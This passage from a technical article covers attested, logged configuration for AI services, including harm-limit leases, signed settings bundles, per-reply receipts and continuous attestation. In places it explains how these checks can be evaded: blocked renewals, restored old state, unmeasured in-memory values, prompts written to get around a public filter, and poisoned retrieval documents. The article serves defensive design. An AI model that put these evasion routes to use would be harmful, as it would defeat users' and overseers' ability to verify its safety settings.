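d78      = H(d7 ‖ d8)
d5678    = H(d56 ‖ d78)
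d1to8    = H(d1234 ‖ d5678)
top hash = H(d1to8 ‖ d910)
```

The claims are statements that the application attaches to the transaction, such as "block_limit = 0.50". In Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions*, the checker then verifies the node's signature on the top hash and confirms that the service's certificate endorses the node. If anyone had changed the limit in the claim, the calculated top hash would differ and the signature would not match.

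A valid receipt proves that the service recorded this change at this position in the ledger. It does not prove that the limit is still 0.50, because the twentieth transaction could have raised it to 0.80 without invalidating the earlier receipt. It also does not prove that any AI server used the value, so the verifier still has to check the AI server's attestation.

The IETF's June 2026 draft, *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts*, would standardise these receipts. It distinguishes them from consistency proofs, which connect an old receipt to a later state of the ledger. A consistency proof would show that nobody had rewritten the earlier record of 0.50, but someone could still have changed the limit since.

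CCF is in commercial use. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing Ledger* lists two services that run on it, one for customers' own records and one for a public record of signed software.

It is also fast enough for settings. In 2023, Howard and colleagues measured these rates on a service with five nodes, using 16-core virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and a test application that stored 20-character messages:

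| Application | Writes per second | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|
| C++, with SGX | 64,800 | 881,000 |
| C++, without SGX | 118,000 | 1,240,000 |
| JavaScript, with SGX | 15,700 | 90,700 |
| JavaScript, without SGX | 33,700 | 219,000 |

SGX therefore reduced the C++ application's write speed by about 45 per cent. In a separate test with one node and one user, a write usually took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds. About one write in 100 triggered a signature and took 2.3 milliseconds. These times don't include copying the change to other nodes, but members would still take far longer to read a proposal than CCF would take to record it.

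### Settings that expire after 60 seconds

An AI server that fetched its limit an hour ago cannot detect whether members have changed it since. The configuration service can solve this by giving the server a lease, which is permission to use the settings for a limited time. The server must renew the lease before it ends or stop serving users.

Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds, the server tries to renew it every 20 seconds, and a hostile host blocks the connection just after the members withdraw the 0.80 limit:

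| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The server renews its lease and receives a limit of 0.80 |
| 12:00:01 | The members' vote to return to 0.50 takes effect |
| 12:00:20 | The server tries to renew, but the host blocks the request |
| 12:00:40 | The host blocks a second attempt |
| 12:01:00 | The lease ends and the server stops |

The withdrawn limit survives for 59 seconds. With an honest host, the server would have received the new limit at 12:00:20, after 19 seconds.

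The true bound is 60 seconds plus any clock error. If the lease ends at a stated time and the server's clock is two seconds behind, the old limit can stay in force for 62 seconds. Counting 60 seconds on the server's own timer is safer, because a timer that runs 0.1 per cent slow adds only 0.06 seconds. The count has to start when the server sends its request. If it started when the answer arrived, a host could delay the answer by 40 seconds and make the lease last 100 seconds. The timer also has to keep counting while the host pauses the VM.

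As with WhatsApp's revocation list, a shorter lease removes bad settings sooner but leaves less time for repairs. The next table assumes 1,000 AI servers that try to renew three times per lease and, as before, one harmful reply every ten seconds across the whole service.

| Lease | Most harmful replies after withdrawal | First servers stop after an outage of | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
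| 15 seconds | 1 or 2 | 10 seconds | 200 |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 40 seconds | 50 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 40 minutes | about 1 |
| 24 hours | 8,640 | 16 hours | fewer than 1 |

The configuration service must also check that its own copy of the settings is current. Any CCF node can answer a read from its own copy of the database. In a test by Howard and colleagues, one node kept answering reads after they shut down the primary, which handles writes. A hostile host could therefore probably isolate one node and let it keep renewing leases with a limit of 0.80.

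The operator can prevent this by making every renewal a write. CCF commits a write only after more than half of the nodes have a copy, so an isolated node cannot commit one. The AI server would have to wait for a receipt, because CCF sends its first response before the write commits. Fifty writes a second is less than 0.1 per cent of the rate measured in 2023.

An operator can also enforce expiry from outside the AI server. In Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, an attested key service regularly replaces the keys that protect users' prompts and gives the private keys only to GPU machines that meet a published policy. A machine that did not receive the next key could not read prompts encrypted with it, even if its own expiry timer had failed.

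### Stopping or continuing on old settings

A server fails closed if it stops when it cannot renew its settings. If the configuration service were down for 30 minutes, AI servers with 60-second leases would stop after about 50 seconds on average. At 1,000 replies a second, users would miss about 1.75 million replies. If the servers continued on their old settings instead, users would notice nothing. Even if the operator needed to withdraw the 0.80 limit at the start of the outage, the service would send about 180 harmful replies during the outage.

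A server cannot distinguish a broken configuration service from a host that is blocking its messages, so it cannot continue only during ordinary outages, when continuing may look like the better choice. If the server continues whenever renewal fails, the host can preserve the 0.80 limit indefinitely, and the 60-second guarantee no longer exists.

The operator can choose a different response for each setting. The server could switch to the pre-approved strict state and stop exporting logs, but keep its old sampling defaults, since these rarely do much harm. A host that blocked renewals could then make the service less useful without making it less safe. A system prompt is harder to replace automatically, so the operator would need a tested fallback prompt or have to let the server stop.

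### Outages, approvers and bad values

A configuration service that every server depends on is a new single point of failure. CCF reduces this risk by replicating the service across several nodes. With three nodes it can lose one and keep running, and with five it can lose two. MarbleRun's free edition has a single Coordinator, but workers receive their parameters when they start, so an outage should mainly prevent new workers from starting. The Enterprise edition can run several Coordinators.

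Extra copies do not help if the same bug crashes all of them, or if the operator turns them all off. Howard and colleagues assume that operators will not deliberately attack the service's availability. A security flaw could be worse than an outage, because an attacker who controlled the configuration service could send every AI server a limit of 0.80. Researchers have broken SGX's protection several times, so the AI servers still need their compiled-in ceiling of 0.60.

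Crash recovery can also bring back old settings. Edgeless Systems' *Backing up and restoring MarbleRun state* tells administrators to stop the Coordinator, copy back an earlier encrypted state file and restart it. A hostile host could do the same with a file from before the limit changed. A client would detect this if it checked for the new manifest's hash, but not if it accepted any manifest signed by the Coordinator.

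One common defence, according to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), is to tie each update to a hardware counter that only goes up. Intel has deprecated SGX's own counters, so some systems use a separate service instead. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes one that keeps an append-only ledger, which a restarted program can use to check whether its saved data is the latest version.

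CCF avoids the problem in normal operation because a crashed node cannot resume from its own disk. It has to rejoin with a new identity and catch up with the others. If so many nodes fail that no majority remains, members can rebuild the service from a single copy of the ledger, but the latest transactions may be missing, including the vote that withdrew 0.80. The rebuilt service has a new certificate, so AI servers can detect the recovery and refuse its settings until members confirm them.

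Even when a configuration server is attested, clients must still trust whoever approves changes. If every CCF member works for the AI company, a vote is an internal review with better records. Adding an auditor helps only if the company cannot pass a change without the auditor's vote. The constitution can give a member a veto, but under the default rules a majority could replace the constitution and remove the veto. A client should check that changes to the constitution also require the auditor's approval.

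Requiring more votes makes emergencies harder to handle, so the constitution could let one engineer lower the harm limit alone but require the auditor's vote to raise it. Edgeless Systems' *State and recovery* warns that the owner of MarbleRun's recovery key can read the Coordinator's raw state, so that key needs similar care. The Enterprise edition can split the key so that several parties must cooperate to use it.

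Finally, an attested configuration server will deliver a harmful value if the members have approved it, just as it would have delivered Cloudflare's oversized feature file. The `validate` function can check sizes and ranges but cannot determine whether a new system prompt will make a model flatter its users, so members would have to test the prompt before voting on it.

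## One flag change followed from review to the user's proof

No company runs the complete system described here. Browsers, confidential-computing companies and ledger services already use most of its parts, but a few exist only as research prototypes. In this example, the operator of the invented service wants to raise its harm limit from 0.50 to 0.80 for 5 per cent of users.

The compiled-in ceiling of 0.60 suggested earlier would block this test, so the operator first has to release a new build with a ceiling of 0.85. Before any user gets a looser limit, anyone who follows the software release log can see that the new build allows it.

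### Review in the repository

The operator keeps its settings in a repository, like source code. An engineer proposes replacing one line:

```
- block_limit = 0.50
+ block_limit = 0.80 if bucket(user, "limit_test", seed) < 500
+               0.50 otherwise
```

The function `bucket` gives each user a number from 0 to 9,999, as in Firefox. The seed is the first number that a public source of randomness publishes after 14:00 on launch day, so the operator can't choose who is in the test. The rule refers to the seed by this description, so reviewers can approve the final text before the number exists.

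Reviewers also need an estimate of the harm. At the rate assumed earlier, the test would let through one additional harmful reply every 200 seconds, or 432 a day.

SLSA 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), covers this kind of review in its new source track, a set of requirements for how changes enter a repository. At Level 4, the highest, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, and one of them may be its author. SLSA's *Source* requires them to approve the final revision, so the engineer can't get approval for 0.60 and then change it to 0.80. Approval for a test environment doesn't carry over to production either.

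The track also requires continuity. If an administrator turns off the review rule for an hour, the operator can claim continuous review only from a later revision. The repository host issues a signed summary of each revision's level, but the summary does not yet include how long a control has been in force. Its list of permitted values also stops at Level 3, although the track has four levels. The operator could add its own label, such as `ORG_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEW`, but would have to document what it means.

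SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from review. Cloudflare's feature file, which changes every five minutes, would need such an exemption. The invented service could grant one for similar files, but the robot should have no access to the harm limit.

### Signing the bundle

After the review, an automated pipeline packs the settings into bundle 12, then hashes and signs the bundle. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes working code for a similar task, signing agent cards, which are JSON documents that describe AI agents to each other. The code is not part of a supported product. In that example, the pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore, gets a certificate that is valid for minutes, signs the card, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. The program that loads the card then checks the signature and the log entry, and checks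 that the signer was the expected pipeline in the expected repository.

There is no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who can change the pipeline can sign, so the pipeline's files need the same two-person review.

Red Hat's program accepts unsigned cards so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An AI server would have to reject unsigned bundles, because otherwise an attacker could get an altered bundle accepted by removing its signature. Red Hat also offers an audit mode that records failures without blocking anything. This mode would be useful during a trial, but the switch for it would have to be part of the attested build.

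The signature covers a statement about the bundle, in a format called in-toto. A short version might look like this:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "settings-bundle-12",
    "digest": {"sha256": "7be1..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "settings-change v1",
  "predicate": {
    "service": "example-chat",
    "sourceCommit": "91fa...",
    "packedBy": "settings-pipeline",
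    "replaces": 11,
    "overlapUntil": "2027-01-11T14:30:00Z",
    "expires": "2027-01-25T14:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

In a real statement, the two type fields contain web addresses. The subject is the bundle, and the predicate contains the claims about it. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches a statement to a file purely by hash, so the name `settings-bundle-12` proves nothing. The server should also read the service name and version number from inside the bundle. If a statement lists several hashes, one match is enough, so the operator should list only SHA-256. An attacker could exploit a weaker hash listed beside it.

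### Where SLSA assumes a build

This example uses an invented predicate because SLSA's own format describes how a platform built something. Parts of that format still suit a settings change.

| Part of SLSA | Use for a settings change |
|---|---|
| Two-person review of the final revision | Fits as it is |
| Readable display of each change | Fits numbers and prompts, but not an adapter's weights |
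| Hash of the finished file | Fits as it is |
| List of dependencies | Can identify the exact revision of the settings repository |
| External parameters | Should be almost empty, since the values belong in the repository |
| Build type and builder | Fit only if packing the bundle counts as a build |
| Start and finish times | Cover the packing, not the period when servers used the bundle |
| Share of users, expiry, version replaced | No standard fields |

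Treating the packing as a build works well if the pipeline reads the settings directly from the repository. SLSA recommends this for build configuration, because a file that someone converted on their own computer is hard to trace back to its source. The same problem arises if engineers change flags on a web page that writes straight to the configuration service. The web page should instead create a proposal in the repository.

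In SLSA's *Build* track, Level 2 protects against tampering after the build, and Level 3 also protects against tampering during it. Level 3 matters more for a secret prompt than for public settings, because anyone can repack public settings without a compiler and compare the hashes, but outsiders cannot do this with a secret prompt.

SLSA does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, so outsiders also need the transparency log.

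### From the log to the reply

The bundle then travels as follows:

1. The pipeline submits the bundle and its statement to a transparency log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
2. The configuration service sends the bundle and the proof to each AI server when the server next renews its lease, usually within 20 seconds.
3. The measured program on the server checks the signature, the log proof, the service name, the version number and the expiry time. It also checks that every value is within the compiled-in limits.
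4. The program extends a runtime register with the bundle's digest, and only then starts using the bundle. Requests already in progress finish under bundle 11.
5. For each new request, the program calculates the user's bucket and applies the matching limit.
6. The program signs a receipt and sends it with the reply.

If a check in step 3 fails, the server keeps using bundle 11 while both its lease and that bundle are valid, then switches to the strict state.

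The operator should send bundle 12 to a few servers first in case it crashes them. This conflicts with rollback protection, because a user's device might receive bundle 12 in one reply and bundle 11 in the next, and reject the second as a rollback. The field `overlapUntil` solves this by letting devices accept both bundles until 14:30.

For a user in bucket 312, the receipt might contain:

```
bundle        12, digest 7be1...
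rule input    bucket 312
result        block_limit = 0.80
request hash  a94c...
reply hash    e5c9...
```

The two hashes prevent the operator from attaching a good receipt to a different reply. They should include a random number known to the user, because otherwise anyone who saw the receipt could guess a short reply and check the guess against the hash.

The prototype in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts a hash of the request and reply into a new hardware report for each answer. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, creating a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The invented service could avoid most of this delay by having the hardware attest a signing key whenever the server loads a bundle. The program would then sign each receipt with that key in well under a millisecond.

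### The check on the user's device

Before sending a prompt, the device checks the hardware report and compares the measurements with the log of software releases. It also replays the server's event log to confirm that bundle 12 was the last one loaded. When the reply arrives, the device does the following:

1. It verifies the receipt's signature with the key in the hardware report.
2. It hashes the request it sent and the reply it received, and compares the results with the receipt.
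3. It looks up the bundle's digest in the settings log and checks the version and expiry.
4. It recalculates the bucket from its own identifier and the public seed. Since 312 is below 500, the limit should be 0.80.

If everything matches, the device has verified that the attested program applied a limit of 0.80 to this reply under a published rule that covers everyone. The receipt would be valid even if the harm score were wrong. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, it caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples.

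The receipt also tells users which group they are in, which some might exploit. Someone who wanted harmful answers could open accounts until one fell into the first 500 buckets. If devices choose their own identifiers, a person could try thousands in a second without opening any accounts. The rule should include only accounts whose identifiers were fixed before the public source published the seed. Then neither the operator nor the user can choose the bucket, but some people in the test may still learn that they have the looser filter and abuse it.

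### Three classes of setting

Sending every setting through this process would be slow, and some settings don't need it. An operator can let a setting change freely within limits fixed in the attested code, require a signed and logged bundle for each change, or require a new build. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the worst value could do and whether a program could recognise that value.

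| Setting | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling defaults | Free within limits | Code can enforce a sensible range, and values within it rarely do much harm |
| Reasoning effort | Free within limits | The operator may need to react to heavy demand, and code can enforce a minimum for each level |
| System prompt | Signed bundle | No simple check can recognise a harmful instruction |
| Model routing | Signed bundle | A different model can change every answer, but companies replace models too often to build in the list |
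| Safety-classifier threshold | Signed bundle | People must weigh the risk of each change, while the build sets the ceiling |
| Adapter selection | Signed bundle | An adapter changes the model, so the bundle must include the hash of its weights |
| Tool permissions | New build | A new tool can send users' data outside the protected environment |
| Logging level | New build | A bad value exposes conversations, and users can't detect it from the replies |

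The limits on reasoning effort would have caught OpenAI's mistake in January 2026 if the minimum for the Extended level had been above the value OpenAI set by accident. Deliberately lowering the effort below the minimum would require a new build, but there is rarely an urgent reason to reduce answer quality below what was promised.

Free settings should be the same for all users of a server, so that the operator can't secretly give one person worse answers. The receipt should still include the settings' values. Otherwise, a customer who noticed a decline in quality couldn't tell whether the operator had moved a setting from one end of its range to the other.

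An operator could change tool permissions and the logging level through the launch file described earlier instead of a new build. Either way, the operator could let engineers turn off a tool or reduce logging immediately, because those changes can't expose more data.

### A million combinations of 20 flags

Approving each bundle does not mean that anyone has tested every product users might get. Twenty independent on-off flags have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them one at a time, at ten minutes each, would take about 20 years.

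Some settings need testing only at their limits. Any draft reply that passes the filter at 0.70 also passes at 0.80, so a test at 0.80 covers the harmful replies that any stricter threshold would allow. This doesn't work for prompts, because a shorter or more cautious prompt is not always safer.

Evaluators can test every pair of the 20 flags in all four combinations (on-on, on-off, off-on and off-off) with only eight tests. In test 1, all flags are off. Each flag is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different four for each flag. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 20 flags. Any two flags are on together at least once, since four plus four is more than seven, and each is on at least once while the other is off, since their sets of four differ. But eight tests would miss many faults that depend on three flags at once.

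The operator can also reduce the number of combinations in use. If each of the 20 flags is on for an independently chosen 5 per cent of users, about 99.7 per cent of users have four or fewer flags on, but there are still 6,196 possible combinations of four or fewer. If the attested program allows each user at most one flag on at a time, there are only 21 combinations, including the one with every flag off, and evaluators could test them all.

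A user also needs to know that the evaluators tested the combination now in use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attach test results to an AI service. The model's developer and an auditor load the model, the test code and the test questions into a TEE, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the score and hashes of all three inputs. Afterwards, a server loads the model only if its hash matches the record, and each reply comes with a signed link to the score.

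Their record covers the model's weights but has no separate field for the service's prompt or harm limit. If the operator raised the limit to 0.80 after the test, the old score would still appear beside every reply. Adding the configuration digest to the record would fix this, but each new bundle would then need a new test.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype would be slow for that. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside a TEE. A test of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. They expect GPUs with TEE support could reduce the slowdown to about five times, so the same test would take roughly 40 minutes. The evaluators could then run the eight tests for pairs of flags one after another in a working day.

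### A pass from MITRE's framework

The closest thing to a standard for this design is a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). It argues that a check at boot is not enough and divides the evidence into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software loaded onto it, and its behaviour while running. The draft recommends checking running software every 60 seconds by default. A component inside or next to the TEE compares the evidence with approved values and publishes a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail.

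The draft includes a control for AI settings that hashes system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when the server loads them, and compares the hashes with an approved list. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping these settings in separate files so that each gets its own hash. They also recommend hashing the policy of the component that issues the verdicts, because somebody who changed that policy could turn a fail into a pass.

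Bundle 12 would fail if its hash were not yet on the approved list. The framework would then revoke the server's access to keys, and it recommends replacing a failed server instead of repairing it. The operator would therefore have to add the new hash before delivering the bundle and keep the old one until every server had switched. If the old hash then stayed on the list, a server could return to bundle 11 and still pass.

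Users would learn less under the draft than they do from a receipt, because they can see only a summary of the server's status, while the detailed evidence goes to the company that runs the application. Both bundles are on the approved list, so a user would see a pass whether the limit was 0.50 or 0.80. The framework also puts verdicts in a public log, which helps catch a company that hides a failure but doesn't show which approved settings the company used.

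A hot-reloaded value could escape the hash check. The draft relies on a Linux feature that measures files as the system loads them, but a server can receive a new limit over the network and keep it only in memory. The draft also excludes attacks that change data without changing what code runs, giving the example of altering a flag called `isAdmin`. Altering a harm limit in memory is the same kind of change. In the invented service, the attested program records each approved bundle itself, but an attacker who could write to its memory could change the limit afterwards without leaving a record.

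The proof-of-guardrail prototype has different gaps. It measures a public filter and its configuration at start-up, then loads the developer's private AI agent, including its prompt. A user can verify which filter ran without seeing the prompt. In simulated attacks, the checks caught all ten changes to the filter's code and all 100 changes to a reply. But every change to the filter's configuration needs a new measurement, and nothing identifies the private prompt, so the developer can change it undetected.

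Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could also study the public filter and write a prompt that gets around it. The safety classifier in their tests ran on an outside company's server, which the TEE did not measure. The proof therefore covered the code that called the classifier, but not the classifier's weights or settings. The invented service would have to run its classifier inside the attested environment or attest it separately.

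### Routers, secret prompts and databases

Many requests pass through other software before they reach the attested server. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed evidence that links an AI service's replies to requests, notes that such software may add default settings, rewrite prompts or insert policy instructions. If a gateway adds a sentence to the prompt, the attested server will correctly hash the altered version. The user's device can detect the change only if it compares that hash with a hash of the text it sent.

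Encrypting the prompt directly to the attested server prevents the gateway from reading or changing it. Spina and colleagues warn that many common load balancers and security gateways decrypt traffic before forwarding it, which breaks the link between the user's connection and the hardware report. They suggest using load balancers that forward traffic without decrypting it, or adding a second layer of encryption that only the attested server can remove.

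Even when the connection is properly encrypted, the gateway can choose a server that is still on bundle 11 during the overlap, or send one customer's requests to the slowest machines. Receipts would show the older bundle but not why the gateway chose that server. The app or web page on the user's device can add instructions before encrypting anything, so its code needs a public release log as well.

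Secret prompts also limit the design because, as with WhatsApp, users can check a prompt's digest but not read its text. The operator could have an auditor assess the prompt. It could also use the method of Schnabl and colleagues, with the secret prompt as another input, and publish only the score. Users would then know how the service performed in the test, but not what instructions the prompt contains on subjects the test left out.

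Settings in databases are the hardest to cover. Suppose the service's rule gives business customers a limit of 0.80 and everyone else 0.50. The rule is in the signed bundle, but each customer's type is stored in an account database. An employee who changes that field changes the person's filter without creating a bundle or a log entry. If the receipt included the customer type, an ordinary user might notice the mistake. But users can't check facts they don't know, such as a fraud score.

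The same applies to documents that a model looks up before it answers. The MITRE draft has a control for a signed list of approved sources, which may contain hashes of document collections or just the addresses of databases. A hash fixes the contents, but if the list gives only an address, anyone with write access can add a document that tells the model to recommend a particular product. Hashing the collection after every change would solve this for a company handbook but would be much harder for a database that thousands of people edit every hour.
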